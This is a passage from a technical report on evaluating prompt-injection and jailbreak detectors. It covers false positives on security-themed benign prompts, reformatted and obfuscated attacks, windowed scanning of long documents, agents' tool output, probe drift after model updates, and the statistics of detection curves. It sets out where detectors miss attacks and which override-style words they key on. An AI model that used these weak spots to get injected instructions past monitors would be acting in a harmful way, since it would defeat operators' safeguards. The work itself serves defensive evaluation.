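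The F1 requirement matters because an operator may accept missing more attacks. When Shire and Kim required only that a detector catch half of the attacks, they found a threshold at which DistilBERT flagged at most 5% of all the hard prompts and detected 78.9% of attacks. ProtectAI's detector, which they didn't train, flagged 8.3% of the public hard prompts at τ = 0.5 and detected 85.8% of the test attacks. Its F1 of 0.904 fell short of the requirement, and it flagged 41.0% of the prompts written for the test.

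Shire and Kim's results for DeBERTa are also inconsistent. They give 15.5% as its lowest false-positive rate on all the hard prompts at any threshold that catches at least half of the attacks, but they also describe a threshold with a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 92.2%. The second result would put F1 at about 0.95 or higher, which would contradict their main finding. The 15.5% fits their other figures better.

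None of these rates predicts what an operator will see in practice. If hard benign prompts make up a share h of benign traffic, then

F = (1 − h) × F_ordinary + h × F_hard

With DeBERTa's rates at τ = 0.5, the overall false-positive rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.5% if security questions make up 1% of benign inputs, and to about 2.8% if they make up 5%. The operator needs both the overall rate and the rate for security questions, because the overall rate may look tolerable while a third of these questions are blocked.

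### Why the threshold can't fix most of these errors

In one training run of DeBERTa, 62.8% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less, 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, and only 5.1% scored in between. Raising the threshold from just above 0.1 to 0.9 therefore lowers the false-positive rate only from 37.2% to 32.1%, so the benign curve is nearly flat across this range and falls steeply on either side.

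For each training run, Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a separate validation set. DeBERTa's thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five runs, yet F1 was almost the same and false-positive rates were similar. The plateau explains this too, because so few scores lie in that range.

A threshold above 0.9 can help only if the attacks score even higher. This seems partly true, since the best thresholds in the sweep bring DeBERTa's rate on the public prompts down to 22.6%. But there may be further differences among scores between 0.998 and 1. Shire and Kim chose their thresholds in steps of 0.002, and a sweep with the same steps can't separate scores in that interval. Jacob and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring PromptGuard's false-positive rate down to 1%.

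Correcting the scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help either. Shire and Kim tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same positive number. It roughly halved DeBERTa's calibration error but left the false-positive rate at 0.5 unchanged, because a score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and so no score crosses it. Using a different threshold after scaling gives no new trade-off between false positives and missed attacks, because scaling preserves the order of the scores and therefore the ROC curve.

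The detectors probably treat certain words and sentence forms as signs of an attack. This can be checked directly in the word-frequency model, which has high weights for words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden". It gave 0.717 to a request to explain why telling a model to disregard its system prompt is risky. Sentence form matters for the neural models too. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public hard prompts that contain an explicit instruction such as "act as a", but 24.7% of the rest. Shire and Kim didn't examine the neural models' internal features, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for those models.

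Benign text unrelated to security can also cause false positives. The word-frequency model flagged 25.2% of 250 texts from the European Court of Human Rights, compared with at most 1.2% of texts on medicine, finance or programming. DistilBERT flagged almost the same share of the legal texts on average, but its rate varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign prompts of their own to the training set. DeBERTa's false-positive rate then fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the hard prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public collections. The problem would have seemed solved if the benchmark had contained only the written prompts. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference to the rate on the public prompts, though training prompts drawn from similar public collections might have worked better. An evaluator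 should therefore take at least some hard benign prompts from a source that the developer didn't use or imitate.

### Benign inputs with the same transformation

A classifier may have a high detection rate on transformed attacks because it detects the attack in its new form, or because it flags anything in that form. Evaluators can tell which by applying the same transformation to benign prompts and measuring how many are flagged. The invented results below are for two classifiers at one threshold.

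| Share flagged | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks | 90% | 90% |
| Transformed attacks | 85% | 85% |
| Original benign prompts | 2% | 2% |
| Transformed benign prompts | 4% | 83% |

The last row shows that classifier B flags transformed harmless text almost as often as transformed attacks, so it is detecting the transformation. Without that row, the two classifiers look equally good. If the two rates were equal at every threshold, the ROC curve for transformed inputs would lie on the diagonal, with an AUROC of 0.5.

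How much this matters depends on the transformation family. Few people send encoded text to a shopping assistant, so its operator might be content to block all of it, although a simple rule that detects encoding would do the same. But every harmless request in another language looks like a translated benign prompt, so a classifier that behaves like B on translations would shut out whole groups of users.

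The evaluator should transform the benign prompts with the same tool, settings and strength as the attacks. The benign set should include both ordinary and hard prompts, and the evaluator should keep their scores from before the transformation to see how much it adds to the false-positive rate.

PIDS-Bench has a partial version of this control. Shire and Kim reformatted each of 333 benign prompts and 333 attacks in three ways: embedding it in structured data, padding it with other text, or adding a prefix resembling a system prompt. At τ = 0.5, their own detectors flagged 78–81% of the reformatted benign prompts. Even if DeBERTa caught every reformatted attack, its detection rate would exceed its false-positive rate by only 19 percentage points. One outside detector, DeBERTa-PI, flagged all of the reformatted benign prompts at both 0.5 and 0.986, so at those thresholds a flag on such an input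 is no evidence of an attack.

All 333 benign prompts came from the hard benign set. DeBERTa already flagged 38.3% of that set before any reformatting, so the format may account for only about half of its 81.1% false-positive rate on the reformatted prompts. This comparison is approximate because the 333 prompts are only part of the set. The same formatting might raise the rate much less on ordinary prompts, which the benchmark doesn't test in this form. The prefix had the largest effect, with 91.8% of benign prompts flagged, but Shire and Kim acknowledge that it is also the change most likely to make a borderline prompt no longer clearly benign.

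The benchmark includes 405 attacks obfuscated with character changes, but no benign prompts with the same changes. The three detectors caught 96.5–98.8% of these attacks at τ = 0.5. The same kinds of character change appear in the training data, so a detector may have learned either to recognize the altered words or to treat any altered word as a sign of an attack. Scoring 405 benign prompts with the same changes would help determine which it learned.

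### Documents scanned in many windows

A classifier that accepts only short texts has to scan a long document in pieces, usually called windows, and commonly flags the document if any window reaches the threshold. Each additional window is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a benign window with probability p. The window passes with probability 1 − p, and if the windows are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The false-positive rate for the document is therefore

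F_document = 1 − (1 − p)^N

DeFuse, the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), looks for hidden instructions that take effect only when a later condition is met. It scores overlapping 15-word windows, moving forward five words at a time, and keeps the highest score, so one wrongly flagged window is enough to flag a benign document. If each window is wrongly flagged with independent probability p = 0.01, the chance of flagging a benign document is about 10% with ten windows and about 98% with 402. The paper gives the 98% figure for a 2,000-word document.

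They ran DeFuse at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on 500 benign documents of each length, cut from a collection of e-mails. The last column below gives the formula's output for p = 2%, which was chosen to fit their results.

| Words | Windows | Measured false-positive rate | Formula with p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 8 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
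| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

(The figure of 402 windows includes four that an inserted attack adds.)

The fit is surprisingly good, given that the windows aren't independent. Neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words, so false alarms tend to cluster, and the true share of flagged windows is probably above 2%. In other collections, the false alarms may be concentrated in a few unusual documents, and the formula would then overstate the rate. However dependent the windows are, a document's false-positive rate lies between p and N × p, where p is the average rate over its N windows.

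For documents of the same length, DeFuse still ranks attacks above benign text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9978. The difficulty is that one threshold can't serve all lengths. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on e-mails from the Enron company and applied it to other collections. When they cut every document to 100 words, the rate stayed between 3.6% and 8.5%. At full length it rose to 46.0% on Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on US government reports. The e-mails average 38 windows and the reports 1,335. Scaling a 5% rate from 38 to 1,335 windows gives

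1 − 0.95^(1335/38) ≈ 83.5%

which is very close to the measured rate, though such close agreement must be partly luck since the calculation uses only average lengths.

Solving the formula for p gives the rate to aim for in each window when the target for the whole document is α:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 398-window document to have a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate per window must be about one in 40,000, assuming the windows are independent. Calibrating on whole documents, grouped by length, is usually easier because it doesn't require that assumption. Either way, longer documents get a higher threshold, so the classifier may miss an attack in a long report that it would flag in a short e-mail.

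Larger windows reduce N. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long texts, found that for most detectors, larger segments lower the false-positive rate but increase the share of missed attacks.

Window length can also change p itself. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors on passages from 300 places in the middle of legal contracts, cut to 24 lengths. Most detectors rarely flagged them. Some flagged nearly everything once a passage reached 16 to 24 tokens, and the share flagged by the first Prompt Guard fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. For such detectors, a threshold set with one window length isn't valid for another.

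### Output from an agent's tools

An AI agent calls tools, such as an e-mail search or a bank-record lookup, and reads their output. An attacker can plant instructions in that output, so developers often scan it with a detector. Tool output is mostly field names, lists and short confirmations, and looks quite different from the prose that evaluators usually use to measure false positives.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on such output. He took two agent benchmarks that come with the correct tool calls for each task, ran those calls without a language model, and recorded the results, which are benign by construction. AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and chat, yielded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. Tau-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, yielded 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks. Liu counted a task as blocked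 if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The table shows six of the detectors at their default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary text | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | FPR, tau-bench | Tasks blocked, tau-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
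| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its rate on tool output. ProtectAI v2 flags few README files, e-mails and web pages but most tau-bench records, while Qualifire Sentinel flags many ordinary texts and almost no tool output. The detectors rank in a fairly similar order by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order). PIGuard gave the highest possible score even to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

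False positives compound across the outputs in a task as they do across the windows of a long document. AgentDojo has about 3.5 outputs per task, so a false-positive rate of 30.1% per output would block about 71% of tasks if the errors were independent. The measured share is 69.1%. For ProtectAI v2 on tau-bench, the same calculation gives 92%, but Liu measured 80.3%, presumably because false positives cluster in certain tasks.

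Format alone accounts for many of the false alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of excerpts from README files but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. On a second set of AgentDojo outputs, removing the field names lowered its false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the same threshold stayed between 73% and 75%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of web pages, reports that one detector's false-positive rate ranged from 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on whether it received a page as HTML, as simplified text or as the outline that screen readers use.

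An operator can bring the false-positive rate back to 1% by setting the threshold using benign tool output, but the detector may then catch few attacks. At that rate, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the unmodified AgentDojo injections and 3.0% without field names. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on inputs of this kind, caught 82.2%. Liu set these thresholds using the same benign outputs he tested on, which slightly favours the detectors. Both benchmarks are simulations, and real tool output is messier, so the percentages will differ in practice.

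Short documents can also produce a high false-positive rate. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged many benign documents when its threshold had been set on prompts typed directly by users, even though each test document fitted into a single window.

### Updates of the underlying model

The false-positive rate can also change when the inputs stay the same. Some guardrails, such as Anthropic's first-stage classifier, compute their scores from the internal activations of the language model they protect. When the developer replaces that model with a newer version, the activations for a given prompt change, and so does the prompt's score. A classifier that reads only the text and has its own weights gives the same scores until someone updates it.

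In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how far the false-positive rate moves when the underlying language model is updated. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations from 4,000 prompts and set its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then swapped in the updated model without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates of public models, and averaged each over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets.

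The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The table gives five examples.

| Update | New FPR as a multiple of the old | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6%; 79.1% | 0.917; 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 41.3%; 68.1% | 0.920; 0.921 |
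| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0%; 57.0% | 0.916; 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8%; 81.4% | 0.987; 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.05 | 73.8%; 36.5% | 0.978; 0.973 |

In the first example, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple of 17.4 is an average of ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed both this increase and the change in the last example, where the probe lost half of its detections.

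If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more benign prompts reach the threshold. When the target false-positive rate is low, a small shift can multiply the actual rate. If benign scores are normally distributed, a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% false-positive rate, and a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises it from 1% to about 15%.

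Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim calculated what the false-positive rate would be if an update changed only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. The calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73.0% when they changed only the mean. The calculation uses scores from after the update, so it can help explain a change in the false-positive rate but can't forecast one.

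It is less certain how common such shifts are. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first half of the study but in only two of nine in the second. Most updates in the first half turned a base model into one that follows instructions, whereas most in the second were later revisions. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because they also used a different prompt format in each half. How often the rate doubles also depends on the target rate. With a threshold set for 5%, it at least doubled in five of the 18 comparisons.

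The operator can restore the target false-positive rate by running the stored calibration prompts through the updated model and applying the quantile rule to the new scores. This requires no new labels. In the nine comparisons of the first half, the average false-positive rate after this step was between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target when the researchers reused 1,000 stored prompts, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target when they used fresh ones.

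Re-setting the threshold after a model update doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row, detection was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% once Shire and Kim had re-set the threshold. The apparent improvement to 79.1% occurred because the update had in effect loosened the threshold. Shire and Kim also tried mapping the new activations back onto the old ones and keeping the threshold. This preserved the AUROC, but one of the two mappings left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every comparison.

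The evidence covers only open models of up to nine billion parameters. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results, with the false-positive rate at least doubling in seven of the first nine comparisons. The stored prompts came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so the study doesn't show how well the repair works on other traffic. Resetting the threshold requires the text of the calibration prompts, because the old scores alone don't show how the updated model will score them.

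## How many inputs a reliable curve needs

An evasion-threshold curve is estimated from a sample of attacks, so it would change slightly if the evaluator drew new attacks from the same sources and transformed them with the same tools. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. On this view, a test of a guardrail classifier estimates its detection rate for all the attacks that those sources and tools could supply.

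A figure such as "70% detection at a 1% false-positive rate" can be wrong for three reasons. The finite set of attacks makes the height of the curve uncertain. The finite set of benign inputs makes the threshold uncertain, so the operator may read the curve at the wrong point. If the claim is about a method of building classifiers rather than one finished product, the result also depends on the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. More data of one kind doesn't reduce the other errors. A threshold set on 200 benign prompts, as in one of the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, stays just as uncertain even if the evaluator adds a million attacks.

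### One threshold

If the threshold is fixed in advance and the attacks are independent, the number of attacks flagged follows a binomial distribution. The textbook 95% interval for a rate p measured on n inputs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this interval is unreliable, especially for rates near 0 or 1. If the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 inputs but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. If a classifier flags every attack in the test, the interval has zero width.

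The Wilson interval avoids most of these problems. For x flagged attacks out of n, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± (z√n / (n + z²)) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

*Reflex-Guard* reports 75% detection (45 of 60 prompts) for its third attack family at a threshold of 0.04. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is 63% to 84%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the detection rate at which 45 or more flags would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 45 or fewer would. Here it runs from 62% to 85%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call the method wastefully conservative and recommend the Wilson interval, among others. However, they find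 that the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the safer choice for a claim about a very low false-positive rate.

### The whole curve

These intervals are valid for a threshold chosen without looking at the attack scores. Drawing one at every threshold gives a band that is too narrow to cover the whole curve, because each interval has its own 5% chance of missing the true rate. With ten independent intervals, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their flagged attacks, so their errors are correlated and the actual chance for ten thresholds is lower, but still above 5%. An evaluator who picks the most favourable point on the curve is also more likely to pick one where the estimate is too high.

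The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once. It limits the largest vertical gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and the true one, and the detection rate is one minus such a distribution. Its three authors proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2, and that no smaller value works:

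P(largest gap > h) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nh²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of error, gives the half-width of the band:

h = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 500 attacks and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), h is about 0.061, so the true curve lies within about six percentage points of the measured one at every threshold. A band of ±2 points needs about 4,600 attacks, from n = ln(2/δ) / (2h²). According to lecture notes from MIT, the inequality holds for any distribution, continuous or not, so it also applies to classifiers that give many inputs the same score.

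The table compares the band with approximate intervals at a single threshold, in percentage points.

| Independent attacks | One threshold, detection near 50% | One threshold, detection near 95% | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 | ±4 | ±14 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±1.9 | ±6.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.4 | ±4.3 |
| 4,600 | ±1.4 | ±0.6 | ±2.0 |

The band has the same width everywhere, so it is needlessly wide where detection is close to 0 or 100%. If the operator sets the threshold from benign inputs alone, a Wilson interval at that threshold is enough. The band is for conclusions about the curve's shape and for thresholds chosen after seeing the curve.

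With the 60 prompts in *Reflex-Guard*'s third family, the band is ±17.5 points. The drop is still clear, since detection is at least 82% at a threshold of 0.03 and at most 18% at 0.07. But 60 prompts are too few to determine the curve's shape between those thresholds. At 0.04, where the measured rate is 75%, the true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 93%.

### Low false-positive rates and the rule of three

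A band of ±2 points is too wide to check a false-positive rate of 1%, let alone 0.1%. At such low rates, evaluators often find no false alarms in the test and then have to work out how high the true rate could still be.

If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of benign inputs, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

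(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting operations without a major injury. None of the published series they checked had a major injury to a blood vessel, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest. By the same rule, an evaluator who wants to claim a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% needs about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms.

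Any false alarm raises the requirement. The table gives the approximate number of benign inputs needed to support the same 0.1% claim.

| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound | Inputs needed for a 0.1% claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

These bounds are one-sided, which suits a claim that the rate is at most some value. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, trace the rule to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

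The rule also applies to missed attacks. *Reflex-Guard* detected all 60 prompts with added noise, but that result is compatible with a true evasion rate of nearly 5%.

### Why a calibrated threshold overshoots its target

About half the time, the calibration set happens to contain too few high-scoring benign inputs, so the quantile rule sets the threshold too low and the realised false-positive rate exceeds the target α.

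Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 scores, about half of them from benign inputs. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign inputs in the sample. Only about half of these thresholds had a false-positive rate below 5% in the population the scores were drawn from, and choosing thresholds by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

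Neyman–Pearson classification aims to miss as few attacks as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a limit with high probability. The method of Tong and colleagues allows fewer false alarms on the calibration set than the target suggests. Suppose the operator allows r false alarms among m benign inputs, by flagging only scores above the (r + 1)th highest. The chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is then at most

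v(r) = sum over j from 0 to r of C(m, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)^(m − j)

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from m. This is the probability of seeing r or fewer false alarms if the true rate were exactly α. The operator takes the largest r for which v(r) is no greater than an accepted risk δ, such as 5%. The next table applies both rules to a 1% target.

| Calibration inputs | Quantile rule allows | Chance of overshoot | Safer rule allows (δ = 5%) |
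|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 68% | no valid threshold |
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 54% | 38 |

With 200 inputs, even a threshold at the highest benign score has a 13% chance of exceeding the target, so the method has no answer. The smallest workable calibration set satisfies (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Solving the rule of three for the sample size gives 59 inputs for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, all with a 5% risk.

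The safer rule raises the threshold, so the classifier flags fewer attacks. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the realised false-positive rate averages about 0.5%, half of what the operator was willing to accept. With 5,000 inputs it averages about 0.8%, so a larger calibration set recovers part of the lost detection.

Tong and colleagues assume that the calibration inputs are independent and come from the same source as future traffic. If the operator calibrates on curated prompts and then serves real users, the guarantee doesn't apply. Tong and colleagues also combine the errors from benign inputs and attacks in one plot, the NP-ROC band. Its horizontal axis shows the false-positive rate that an operator can be confident of not exceeding, and the band gives lower and upper limits on the detection rate at each value.

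### Variants of one seed are not independent

All the formulas so far count independent inputs, but the scores of variants of one seed tend to be correlated.

Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information by the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the idea to the statistician Leslie Kish, gives the formula for groups of equal size:

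design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of variants per seed, and ρ is the within-seed correlation, the share of total variance that lies between seeds. The effective number of inputs is the actual number divided by the design effect.

Suppose an evaluator has 100 seeds with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 variants carry about as much information as 182 independent attacks. At a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±7 points, compared with ±3 if the variants are treated as independent.

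Adding more variants of each seed helps very little after the first few. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 seeds are worth 133 independent attacks at two variants each, 182 at ten and 198 at a hundred, with a limit of 100/0.5 = 200. Ten variants each makes 1,000 inputs, and the same number of inputs made from 500 seeds with two variants each is worth 667 independent attacks. The 795,000 variants that Armstrong and colleagues made from 159 requests would be worth at most 318 at this correlation.

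The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, but Miller gives a comparable real case. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages, much like seeds with ten translated variants. For the Anthropic model he tested, the standard error that allows for this grouping was 1.88 times the naive one. That implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a within-question correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. These figures describe a language model's correct answers, and a classifier's flags could be more or less correlated.

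The correlation also changes along the curve. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that precision at a threshold depends on how strongly the flags are correlated within a group, and that the correlation of the scores is a poor substitute. In one experiment, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median score and about 621 at the 95th percentile. A curve therefore has no single effective sample size, and the evaluator has to estimate ρ from the flags at each threshold of interest. Attacks and benign inputs also need separate estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which studies repeated yes-or-no judgements, points out that pooling the two classes makes an accurate classifier's answers look highly correlated merely because they are correct in both.

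An effective sample size is an approximation, and the guarantees of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz and Neyman–Pearson formulas don't hold when it is used in them. A simple alternative is to draw one variant at random from each seed, which makes the inputs independent if the seeds are. With 100 seeds, this gives a band of ±14 points for the whole curve. The same concern about independence applies to benign inputs, such as windows cut from one document or tool outputs from one task.

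### Resampling whole seeds

Bootstrapping estimates the error without a value for ρ. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the existing data with replacement and observes how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases and calls this the standard remedy for clustered data. For an evasion-threshold curve with m seeds, the procedure is as follows.

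1. Draw m seeds at random with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every variant of a seed each time the seed appears.
3. Compute the curve from these variants.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for instance 2,000 times.
5. At each threshold, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the detection rates.

Resampling gives an interval for each threshold. For a band over the whole curve, the evaluator records the largest gap between each resampled curve and the original, and uses the 95th percentile of these gaps as the band's half-width.

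Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, since a formula gives the clustered standard error directly. Bootstrapping is more useful for the detection rate at a given false-positive rate, which depends on both the attack sample and the benign sample. In each round, the evaluator resamples both, sets the threshold again from the new benign sample and computes the detection rate on the new attack sample, so the interval includes the sampling error from both.

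The choice of resampling unit matters more than the number of resamples. Liu used 1,000 resamples in his test on agents' tool outputs, but grouped the outputs by task only for the share of tasks blocked. False alarms tended to cluster within tasks, so his intervals for single outputs are probably too narrow.

Bootstrapping fails when the sample contains no errors. If the classifier flags every attack, the detection rate is 100% in every resample, and the interval shrinks to a single point. The rule of three, applied to the number of seeds, gives a more realistic interval. Bootstrapping is also unreliable when there are few seeds, or when a strict false-positive target and a small benign set make the threshold depend on two or three high benign scores.

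### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

Some attacks are hard for every classifier to flag. If two classifiers receive the same attacks, the evaluator can compare their decisions input by input, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in attack difficulty.

Suppose classifier A flags 400 of 500 independent attacks and classifier B flags 375, a difference of five points. Both flag 360 of them, only A flags 40, only B flags 15 and neither flags 85. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a standard error of

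√(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.75 × 0.25/500) ≈ 2.6 points

and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 10.2 points, so B might be as good as A. For the paired comparison, each attack counts as 1 if only A flags it, −1 if only B does and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is

√((55/500 − 0.05²)/500) ≈ 1.5 points

The interval now runs from 2.1 to 7.9 points, which is fairly good evidence that A detects more of these attacks. Miller recommends paired comparison wherever possible because it makes the estimate more precise without requiring more data. He also gives a clustered version for related questions, which suits test sets with several variants per seed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements paired and clustered methods for evaluations of language models.

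The two classifiers should operate at the same false-positive rate, so each needs its own threshold. These thresholds are also uncertain, which a bootstrap can account for if every round uses the same resampled seeds and benign inputs for both classifiers.

### Differences between training runs

Using more test inputs does not reduce the variation between training runs. In Shire and Kim's benchmark, DeBERTa's selected threshold varied between 0.01 and 0.904 across runs.

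With F1 of at least 0.95, the lowest false-positive rate on public hard prompts was 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT. These are averages over five runs, with spreads of 5.8 and 9.9 points. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 95% interval for DeBERTa's average is about ±7 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two models is about five points. The difference itself is also about five points, so five runs are too few to tell which model has the lower rate.

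Variation between training runs doesn't matter to an operator testing one finished classifier until its developer retrains it, and then the test has to be run again. To support a claim about a training method, an evaluator needs several training runs and should draw a separate curve for each. If the curves drop steeply at different thresholds, their average slopes gently and resembles none of them.

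## What the curve says about detection in real use

An evasion-threshold curve shows, within its error band, how many of a particular set of transformed attacks one version of a classifier flags at each threshold, provided the transformed inputs are still attacks and there are enough of them. To work out how many attacks the classifier will catch in a live service, and how much harm it will prevent, operators also need to know about the attackers, the traffic and the system around the classifier.

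### The mix of attacks

Real attacks arrive in proportions that the evaluator doesn't control. If family f makes up a share π_f of them, and the classifier detects a share D_f(τ) of that family, overall detection is a weighted average:

D(τ) = Σ π_f × D_f(τ)

The same formula applies to any other grouping of attacks. Results for two of Meta's classifiers in *When Benchmarks Lie* show how much the formula's weights matter. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to catch override attempts, flagged 36.7% of the plainly harmful requests and 48.5% of the jailbreaks.

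| Harmful requests as a share of attacks (the rest are jailbreaks) | Llama Guard 3 detects | Prompt Guard 2 detects |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 38% |
| 50% | 63% | 43% |
| 10% | 36% | 47% |

Llama Guard 3 detects more attacks overall if harmful requests make up more than about 24% of the attacks. It also had a higher false-alarm rate, 3.0% compared with 0.4%. An operator who doesn't know the mix of attacks can conclude only that Llama Guard 3 would detect between 28.9% and 97.4% of them, the rates for its worst and best groups. A pooled curve doesn't narrow this range unless its weights match the real mix.

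The lower end of the range deserves the most attention because attackers choose what they send. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, argue that evaluators should judge a security classifier by the worst attack within an attacker's assumed abilities rather than by average performance. For a set of family curves, that means using the lowest curve at each threshold, and which family is lowest may change with the threshold.

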